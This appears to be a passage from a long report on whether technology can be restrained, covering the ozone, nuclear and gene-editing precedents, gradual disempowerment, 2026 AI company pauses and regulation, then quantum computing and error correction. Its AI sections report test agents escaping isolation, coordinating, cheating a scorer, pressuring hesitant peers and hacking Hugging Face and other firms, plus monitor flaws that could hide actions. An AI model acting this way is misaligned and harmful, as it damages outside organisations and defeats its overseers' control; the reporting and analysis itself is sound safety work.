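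Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators and spray cans when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years later, in 1987. They later tightened it to require rich countries to end nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010, 36 years after the warning.

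The treaty controlled the production and use of an entrenched technology, which is the harder half of Collingridge's dilemma. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid poorer countries to switch. Scientists could check the results by measuring the air, and in 2018 they reported new emissions of a banned CFC, which other researchers traced partly to eastern China. The emissions then fell. Refrigeration kept improving throughout, because governments restricted one group of chemicals and allowed other ways of keeping food cold.

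**Nuclear weapons.** Governments have partly controlled the spread of nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The main treaty against their spread opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first bombs. Limiting the spread was easier because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make, the plants that produce them are large enough for inspectors to monitor, and many countries could rely on an ally's weapons. Fear of retaliation has discouraged countries from using the weapons they have.

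None of this stopped the arms race between the countries that already had nuclear weapons. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has since fallen to about 12,000. Luck may also help explain why nuclear war has been avoided, since several false alarms could have started one.

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that can affect the child's descendants as well as the child. Several countries had outlawed it by the 1990s, long before the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it practical in the 2010s. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and for years afterwards no one else publicly reported a birth from an edited embryo.

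More than 70 countries prohibit heritable gene editing in humans. They have controlled this use of CRISPR without slowing the technology's development, and doctors now use it to treat sickle-cell disease with changes that patients cannot pass on to their children. Although one determined scientist broke the ban, it has been fairly easy to maintain because demand is low. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have doctors screen their embryos instead.

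All four cases are relative successes, so they are little evidence of how often restraint works. It has failed before: European governments agreed in 1899 not to use shells that spread poison gas, but both sides used gas in the First World War. In these four cases, restraint lasted where the controlled activity offered limited advantages, a substitute existed, or outsiders could detect cheating. Those conditions matter more than the speed of the science, although fast progress leaves less time to create them.

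The cases also differ in what people controlled. People often limited how a technology was used, sometimes limited its spread, and rarely slowed research. Nobody has ever set the pace of technology as a whole. If control means setting that pace, progress has always been beyond human control, and acceleration would not change that.

### Losing control without a jump

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how people could lose control without any single event causing it, which they called gradual disempowerment. Restraint is harder in this case because people can't point to an event they want to prevent. The researchers argue that governments and companies have a reason to serve people's interests because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. If AI does the work more cheaply, organisations that replace people gain an advantage over those that don't. Each replacement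 may be sensible on its own, but together they remove the reason for serving people.

The changes would also reinforce one another. *Position*, a conference paper on the argument, gives the example of a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits and so has little incentive to represent its citizens. That state could also use AI to influence culture and behaviour, making it harder for citizens to organise against it. This could happen without any AI system disobeying its designers or suddenly becoming much more capable. The paper concludes that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this outcome, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

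Race dynamics push people towards a loss of control, in the terms used above. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts both people passively giving up control and AI systems actively undermining it as loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, objects that the argument does not show how everyone would lose power. People who own companies and other assets would still receive income after wages disappeared, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The few politicians and executives in charge could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose their position, and would have strong reason to agree on a way to keep it. The essay therefore concludes that power would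 probably end up with a small group of people, unless the AI systems have harmful aims. Its rough guess is that a world where AI is well aligned but all humans lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would be disempowered, but people outside the small group still could be. The objection also depends on what "aligned" means. An AI system might do what its developer asks today without protecting the developer's interests over decades, and competition could favor such systems.

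Jedlička objects instead that the argument treats people as onlookers. It includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that restrains it, although disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. He also expects countries with different institutions to follow different paths, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely. His examples only partly support him. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, but he acknowledges that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Workers employers no longer needed would also have lost the power to strike.

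*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow process gives people time to understand what is happening and respond, with AI to help them. More time helps if institutions are just slow, but it helps less against entrenchment, because companies, governments and households would spend the same years building their work around AI. By the time the loss of influence was obvious, reversing it could mean giving up services people depended on.

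## Whether companies and governments can slow or steer AI

In 2026 four AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, held back some of their own work. Earlier arguments about losing control of AI relied mostly on laboratory tests and comparisons with other technologies. The 2026 events are more direct evidence because the break-ins affected real companies and the pauses cost money.

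### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with weaker safeguards than the public versions have. It ran the models as agents and tried to cut them off from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both barriers, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, to look for answers to the test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents involved over seven days. The agents also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

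The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, while trying to score well on a test that was partly beyond them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Earlier training had also rewarded some elaborate cheating. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scoring program would also check their method. The program didn't check it, so days of intrusion did not raise their scores.

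Developers could have predicted the cheating, which they have seen in AI systems for at least a decade. It was more surprising that agents working on different tasks divided up the work, asked one another for help and took on one another's goals. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised. When one agent hesitated for this reason, another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed this behaviour.

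Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. It lost control for a time under the European Union's definition, because it could not reliably direct hundreds of agents that were pursuing aims no one at the company had set. The *International AI Safety Report* has a stricter definition, which the incident did not meet because OpenAI still had a clear way to regain control. Once staff understood what was happening, they stopped the tests and quarantined the main model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. Their time to do this may have been limited, though. Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters on the day the company raised the alarm.

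### Weeks to notice, months to disclose

An off switch helps only if people know they need to use it. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. An internal team noticed signs of this within days, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what the agents were doing. Staff finished rebuilding the affected service on 8 July, and agents got back onto the internet the same day. The alert that exposed them came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised access and eight days after they began running code on Hugging Face's servers.

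Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected its models to the attack on 20 July and announced this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Much of OpenAI's delay was therefore an ordinary organisational failure, in which one part of the company knew something that another part needed to know.

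KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar cases that other companies then found. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta said in August that its Muse model had hacked a company after an outside testing firm accidentally gave the model internet access. Google disclosed in September, only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

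These numbers are hard to read as a trend because companies looked much harder after July than before. The break-ins also happened during tests of hacking ability, in which developers deliberately encourage behaviour that they try to prevent in products. But the count may be too low. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Transluce, a research lab, also found agents trying to hack a Canadian government website but could not confidently identify who was running them, and therefore whom to ask to stop them.

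The damage so far has been small, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this is no reason for comfort. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. This is one executive's forecast, and it assumes that defences improve more slowly than the agents do.

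OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That would be much faster than 54 days. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches, so a company that skips it saves money.

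The new defences also depend on AI. OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the rebuilt training environment. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents found no easy way to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. It said they did find previously unknown flaws, which it used to strengthen the system. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems of its own. Engineers can therefore use AI to speed up their side of the contest too, which weakens the premise that people steer at a fixed pace.

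It is less clear that they can keep up. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

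### What the companies paused

Both leading companies have shown that they can stop parts of their own work. The table lists the main cases but omits some training environments that Anthropic paused during the summer. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and pre-training is the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
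|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and research use of its most advanced models | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From late September, and still cited as held back on 18 November |
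| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

The dates of the September pause come from OpenAI. The pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*, citing NBC News, instead places the decision a few hours after OpenAI disclosed on a Friday that its agents had behaved unpredictably on US government websites. That Friday was 25 September, so the full pause would have lasted only six days.

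All of these pauses were partial. In August OpenAI continued with smaller training runs, evaluations and product work. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic is continuing with smaller research projects. New models also kept arriving, so the pauses were hardly noticeable from new products alone. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after announcing its August pause, and after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Epoch AI was able to test a GPT-6.2. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it made its delay public.

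How far a company falls behind by pausing depends on how fast its rivals move. If AI ability doubles every four months, a rival gains about 8% during a two-week pause and 27% during a six-week one. These are upper limits on the gap, because a company that keeps experimenting during a pause also improves. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because a few months often separate the leading American companies, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 extra employees to safety work, including some senior technical leaders. The company went public on 19 November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so outside shareholders now bear part of the cost of any delay.

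Anthropic's delay is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses about how companies behave in a race. OpenAI stopped because its systems had already escaped, and it could hardly have carried on as before. Amodei says that no incident or suspected incident prompted Anthropic's decision. If that is right, a leading company gave up some of its lead as a precaution while its rivals were free to continue, contrary to a simple account of race dynamics. It gave up little, however, and it alone decides when the delay ends. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

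A company's promises are a poor guide to what it will do, so outsiders can't count on restraint until they see it. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and nine months later it delayed a model over safeguards anyway. It had also loosened an earlier commitment. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in 2023 the company promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old commitment and that its current policy does define thresholds for the fourth level.

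### Slowing the whole industry

A company that pauses alone falls behind, so Amodei's September essay proposes slowing everyone. His reasons are the Hugging Face incident and his belief that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Employees of AI companies had already titled an open letter "Pacing the Frontier". By pacing, Amodei means slowing development without halting training, so that companies have enough time to make their models safe, with outsiders checking that they have done so.

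He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time. Current models sometimes deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers now have something to study. He estimates that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. *Pacing consensus*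 (Sloan, 2026) quotes a slightly earlier statement by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who said that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer.

Evaluators inside companies would check compliance with limits on AI, as counting ships did for the naval treaty of 1922, although training runs are much easier to hide than battleships. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the commitment excellent but says the companies have not yet given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. This gap is serious because an evaluator would need to see a company's training methods to tell whether it was keeping to a limit.

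The effect of a slowdown also depends on what companies agree to slow. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse and give the public more time to adapt, but it would not affect recursive self-improvement, which uses models inside the company. Unreleased models can also cause harm. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

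When a newly trained model advances its capabilities, Anthropic will, as a trial, wait 14 days before using the model to help develop a stronger one, so that researchers can examine it first. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Any minimum wait rules out the mathematical singularity in Ord's analysis, but the length makes a big difference in practice. A 14-day wait allows up to 26 rounds a year, compared with six for 60 days and four for 90. Progress could be very fast even with six rounds a year if each brought a large gain, but people would have two months to examine each model before it was used to develop the next.

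In late September Anthropic, OpenAI and several other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, agreeing to police themselves. Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. But it is voluntary, so it restrains only companies that would slow down if they could trust the others to do the same. Public statements by Amodei and Altman suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI would. It seems doubtful that every rival would, and a single capable company that doesn't slow down is enough to put pressure on the rest. PYMNTS, for example, ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

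### The case against slowing

Trump thinks the fears are exaggerated and plans no limits of his own. The Insider reports that he told journalists that people want to slow American progress because the United States is well ahead of China, and that he would keep it there. He thinks slowing down would give away a lead the country may not recover. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If that is true, even a small risk of losing the race could outweigh a large gain in safety.

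Amodei accepts part of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also thinks AI can be built safely and its benefits are too great to give up. In his first essay, he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, more people will die of those diseases for each year AI is delayed. His own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

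Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the United States can slow down without losing its lead. American models are generally 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that, so the United States would stay ahead even if China did not slow down at all. The year or two that Amodei would like would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too or the United States held it back.

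Amodei supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These restrictions make it safer for American companies to slow down, but they also give Beijing a reason to see his proposal for pacing AI development as a way to keep China behind. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

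Zvi considers the Chinese threat a weaker objection than Amodei does, because he thinks the American lead is larger and doubts that China would push the frontier far by itself. He also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. If so, Amodei's only real objection is the lack of an agreement, which diplomacy could in principle resolve. If not, his case depends on the claim that AI can be built safely, which Zvi says Amodei asserts without explaining.

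Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting in September to share information about the risks of AI and coordinate on safety, and the two countries are to set up a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline could help in a case like Hugging Face, in which the victim didn't know whose agents were attacking it. The agreement addresses loss of control, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI or let either one check what the other is doing.

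### Laws and the pace of new models

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The European Union's AI Act supports the comparison. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The Commission's powers to enforce those rules began in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. In that time, METR's time horizon rose from 30 seconds, for a model released in 2022, to at least 16 hours. The Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were also due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, August 2028.

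New York has moved faster. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed it that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Eighteen months is quick for a law of this kind, but a time horizon that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold in that time. Between the governor's signature and the start date, Anthropic alone announced several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

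A law that arrives late can still be useful, since a duty to report incidents also applies to later models. The law's scope may matter more than its start date. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, and the Hugging Face attack came from such work. A reporting deadline also doesn't help much until the developer notices the incident, which took OpenAI nearly eight weeks.

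Amodei's second essay proposes American legislation that would require developers to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block either step if the risks were unacceptable. Zvi supports the aim but doubts that risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to get around them. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's AI law and a separate policy of its own. Both want states to remain free to go further than Congress, which would let faster legislatures act first.

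Congress might take years to grant powers of this kind, but a regulator that already had them could stop a single training run without waiting for a new law. It would need evidence from inside the companies and staff who understood the models well enough to decide within weeks. Amodei wants companies to start setting common standards voluntarily, because he expects AI to advance a long way before any law grants these powers.

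## What a quantum computer does and how far the machines have come

Reading the result of a quantum computation gives only one answer and destroys the rest, so a quantum computer cannot try every possible answer at once and then pick out the right one. A machine that could do this would make almost all computing faster, and people who expect quantum computing to speed up progress in general often believe that quantum computers work this way.

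### Amplitudes, interference and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, might be a single ion or a tiny superconducting circuit. Two numbers called amplitudes describe its state, one for 0 and one for 1, and the square of each gives the probability of that result. A qubit with amplitudes of 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1 gives 0 in 36% of measurements and 1 in 64%. Measuring the qubit replaces its original state with the result, so a second measurement gives the same result.

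Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative. When two routes through a computation lead to the same result, their amplitudes add, so a positive one can cancel a negative one. Physicists call this interference. For example, an operation called the Hadamard gate turns a qubit that is certainly 0 into one that gives 0 or 1 with equal chances, like a tossed coin. Tossing a coin again leaves it just as random, but applying the gate again makes the qubit certainly 0. The two routes to 1 have amplitudes of 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, and the two routes to 0 have 0.5 each, which add up to 1.

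Two qubits have four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each further qubit doubles the number. Fifty qubits have about a quadrillion. A single operation can change all of them, which is why people say a quantum computer tries every answer at once. But measuring fifty qubits gives only fifty bits. As IBM (2026) puts it, "each run of a quantum circuit returns one result". If a program worked out a quadrillion answers with equal amplitudes and then measured the qubits, it would return one of them at random, which is no better than guessing.

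A useful quantum algorithm therefore has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, even though its designers don't know beforehand which answers are wrong. Researchers know how to do this for only some problems.

### Which problems get faster

| Problem | Example | Known speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Some problems with a mathematical pattern | Factoring large numbers | Exponential, compared with the best known ordinary method |
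| Simulating quantum matter | How the electrons in a material behave over time | Exponential in some cases |
| Search without any structure to exploit | Finding a password by trial and error | Quadratic |
| Most everyday computing | Word processing, web pages, accounts | None |

With an exponential speed-up, a quantum computer's advantage multiplies as the problem grows. An ordinary computer that stores every amplitude of a quantum system needs about 1,000 times as much memory for every ten two-state particles added, while a quantum computer needs only ten more qubits. The gap is often smaller in practice because ordinary computers can approximate many quantum systems well.

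*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (Manabe, Gu and Pan, 2026) lists factoring and unstructured search as proven speed-ups, and simulating quantum matter as a potential one. Shor's algorithm provably factors numbers quickly by using interference to find a repeating pattern, but nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't also factor quickly.

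### Grover's search algorithm

The quadratic speed-up comes from an algorithm that Lov Grover, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, published in 1996. Suppose one item in a million is the right one, and a program can check whether an item is right but gives no hints about where to look. Guessing one at a time takes 500,000 guesses on average.

1. Give every item an amplitude of 0.001, so that each has a one-in-a-million chance of being the result.
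2. Run the checking program on all the items together, so that it changes the sign of the right item's amplitude to −0.001. The chances stay the same, because squaring removes the sign.
3. Replace each amplitude with twice the average minus its current value. The average is still almost exactly 0.001, so the wrong items stay close to 0.001, but the right one rises to 0.003.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the right item's amplitude is close to 1, then measure.

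At first, each repetition adds about 0.002 to the right item's amplitude. After k repetitions the amplitude is sin((2k + 1)θ), where sin θ = 1/√N and N is the number of items. For a million items, the amplitude is closest to 1 after 785 repetitions. Stopping after 100 gives a 4% chance of success, compared with 0.01% for 100 guesses. Continuing to 1,570 reduces the chance to almost zero, so the programmer has to know when to stop.

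In the 1990s Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that no quantum algorithm can do much better than Grover's, because unstructured search always needs a number of checks at least proportional to √N. They compared a run in which one item is right with a run in which none is. Each check can increase the distance between the two final states by at most 2/√N on average, so it takes on the order of √N checks before a measurement can tell them apart. Christof Zalka later proved that no other algorithm gives a better chance of success for the same number of checks.

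The proof applies only when the problem has no structure to exploit. If the million items are in alphabetical order, an ordinary computer can find any of them in at most 20 steps by repeatedly halving the list. The speed-up is also measured in steps rather than seconds. If each quantum check takes 1,000 times as long as an ordinary one, Grover's algorithm is slower than guessing for lists of up to about 2.5 million items.

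### How error correction works

Quantum computers make far more errors than ordinary ones. Helios, a 98-qubit machine from the company Quantinuum, is among the most accurate. Ransford, Allman and colleagues (2025) report in *Helios* that the machine's operations on pairs of qubits fail about once in every 1,270 times. At that rate, a program with 10,000 such operations would finish without an error about once in 2,700 runs.

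Error correction spreads the information of one logical qubit over many physical qubits, which are the actual ions or circuits. To find errors, the computer uses extra qubits to check whether neighbouring physical qubits agree, because measuring the physical qubits directly would destroy the information. In the simplest code, three qubits all hold the same value. If the first and second disagree but the second and third agree, the first has probably flipped. The checks show this without revealing the value. Real codes must also catch errors in the signs of the amplitudes.

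More physical qubits can correct more errors, but they also introduce more, so adding them reduces errors overall only if their error rate is low enough. *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010) describes a 1996 theorem that if every component's error rate is below a fixed threshold, a quantum computer can run a computation of any length as reliably as its users like. For the surface code, a widely used error-correction design, *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) puts the threshold between 0.5% and 1.14% per operation, depending on the assumptions.

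The size of a code is usually given as its distance d, the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without any check noticing. Codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 can correct one, two and three errors. If p is the physical error rate and p_th the threshold, then roughly

logical error rate ∝ (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

If p is a tenth of the threshold, raising the distance by two cuts the logical error rate tenfold. If p is half the threshold, the same increase only halves the rate. If p is twice the threshold, the rate doubles, so adding qubits makes logical errors more frequent.

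An ordinary computer, called the decoder, uses the checks to work out which errors have occurred. It has to keep up because some operations cannot start until it has finished with the earlier data. Suppose decoding takes twice as long as collecting the data. New checks pile up while the machine waits, so each wait is twice as long as the one before. After 20 such operations, the wait is about a million times as long as the first.

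T gates are among the operations that have to wait. Ordinary computers can efficiently simulate circuits made only of Clifford gates, a family that includes the Hadamard gate. Adding T gates lets a quantum computer run any quantum algorithm, but T gates are harder to protect from errors. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) therefore distinguishes several milestones that headlines tend to merge: storing a logical qubit below the threshold, decoding in real time, computing with logical qubits, and detecting errors without correcting them.

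### Storing and using a logical qubit

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reports that Google reached the first of these milestones with its Willow chip. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used a different code to store a logical qubit far more reliably in Helios. The last row of the table extends each machine's results to larger codes.

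| | Willow | Helios |
|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits used at distance 7 | 101 | 73 |
| Logical errors per million rounds of checks | 1,430 | 5 |
| Fall in the error rate when distance rises by two | 2.1-fold | 12-fold |
| Time for one round | 1.1 microseconds | A few milliseconds |
| Physical qubits for an error rate below one in a million | 1,457 | 121 |

The Helios result is a large improvement, even if Willow's error rate is the lower figure of 772 per million given in Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. But the Helios figure of five per million is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs, with an uncertainty range of about three to nine per million. Judging by the speed of its decoders, Helios is also thousands of times slower, taking roughly an hour to run a million rounds that Willow would finish in about a second.

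Both distance-7 experiments stored a single logical qubit and decoded the data afterwards. Google decoded in real time only at distance 5. Google also ran a simpler code, which catches only one type of error, and found unexplained bursts of errors about once an hour. If such bursts persist, they limit how far larger codes can reduce the error rate.

Lavasani and colleagues also tested operations on pairs of logical qubits. At distance 5, errors were about 14 times rarer than with unprotected qubits, but the test used only Clifford gates. A distance-7 version would not have fitted on the machine, because two logical qubits would need 146 physical ones.

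In December, Quantinuum (2026) announced a computation on Helios that could use any type of operation and decoded errors in real time. The decoder had to guide seven decisions while the program ran. In a separate test, the decoder reduced the error rate per layer of operations from 10.79% to 0.719%, which is still about one error in 140 layers. Computing with logical qubits therefore remains much less reliable than storing one in the best experiments.

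In November 2025 a Harvard-led team demonstrated error correction, logical operations and the removal of accumulated errors together in a system of 448 atoms, according to Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025). The lead author, Dolev Bluvstein, said many technical challenges remained before such a machine could reach millions of qubits.

### IBM's 70 logical qubits

IBM's largest experiment used many more logical qubits but protected each one much less. In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago ran a circuit on 70 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones. With so few spare qubits, the checks could detect an error but not show how to fix it, so the researchers threw away every run in which a check failed.

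Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) describe a revised version with 64 logical qubits in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*. It kept about one run in 2,600 and produced 1,389 results in 14.5 minutes. They acknowledge that this method cannot scale indefinitely. If the share of good runs keeps falling at the same rate as circuits get longer, a circuit twice as long would produce a result every 27 minutes, and one four times as long would produce a result every 350 years.

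IBM's machines have run far fewer logical qubits when they correct errors instead of discarding faulty runs. *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) reports experiments with up to three logical qubits on a newer IBM chip, Nighthawk. At distance 5, a stored logical qubit had an error rate of 0.9% per round.

The US Department of Energy is running a competition to build a scientifically useful quantum computer by 2028. IBM (2026) gives the target as 100 logical qubits and 100,000 "hard operations" by late that year, and says its experiments have reached up to 70 logical qubits and 438 hard operations. According to OKDIARIO's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits*, neither the announcement nor IBM's blog defines a hard operation. The term probably means a T gate, although the July circuit contained 468 T gates, not 438.

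Going from 438 to 100,000 is about a 230-fold increase, and the number would have to double every 3.7 months starting from July 2026. Reliability also has to improve. A program with 100,000 hard operations has a reasonable chance of finishing without an error only if each operation fails less than about once in 100,000 times. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* cites a logical T gate that failed about once in 385. Funding is also uncertain because Congress has not yet approved most of the competition's $215 million.

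### Disputed claims of quantum advantage

Quantum advantage means that a quantum computer has done something that ordinary computers cannot do in a reasonable time. A claim of quantum advantage is judged against the best known method for ordinary computers, so a better method can later overturn it. In 2019 Google's 53-qubit chip took 200 seconds to produce samples from a random circuit. Google estimated that a supercomputer would take 10,000 years to do the same. Other researchers soon cut that estimate to two and a half days, according to *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026). They eventually used ordinary computers to produce better samples faster than the chip had.

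The results of random circuits are also hard to verify, because ordinary computers can't check them if they can't simulate the circuit. IBM and the University of Chicago tried to solve this problem in their July experiment. They first ran a circuit of Clifford gates, whose accuracy they could measure. They then added T gates only where they would not disturb the error checks, so they could still calculate a minimum accuracy for the harder circuit. IBM's head of research said the field was "firmly in the quantum advantage era".

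The claim did not last long in its original form. By August, Manabe and colleagues had calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 published results in 37 minutes on 256 graphics chips. They estimated that matching the quantum computer's output with the same accuracy would take about 11 minutes, compared with the quantum computer's 16. Their shortcut worked because the qubits were arranged in a line, so IBM's team arranged them in a ring, which made the method impractical for the new circuit.

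In November Qiu and colleagues reproduced the ring experiment with a different method. Eight graphics chips took 864 seconds to produce as many samples as the quantum computer had produced in 870. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the chips' samples had a guaranteed accuracy of at least 0.908, compared with 0.349 for the quantum computer. They say the experiment's verification method made the circuit easier to simulate. Its error checks left so few places for T gates early in the circuit that 313 of the 314 came after layer 50 of 73, where they make simulation only slightly harder.

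IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* describes two other claims from July about how simulated quantum materials behave. In both cases the leading ordinary methods disagreed with one another, so the researchers instead compared results from different quantum machines or noise conditions. Agreement between those results makes it less likely that they are just noise, but a better ordinary method could still exist.

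*Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026) argues that the strongest experiments have already achieved it, but reports that less than half of the community seemed to agree. Some of the disagreement is about verification. Ransford and colleagues say that random circuits on Helios are well beyond what ordinary computers can simulate, while IBM's *Quantum Advantage Tracker* does not count random-circuit experiments that nobody can verify. Achieving quantum advantage this way would not by itself make the machines useful, because sampling from a random circuit is a benchmark with no intended practical use.

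### Roadmaps and delivery

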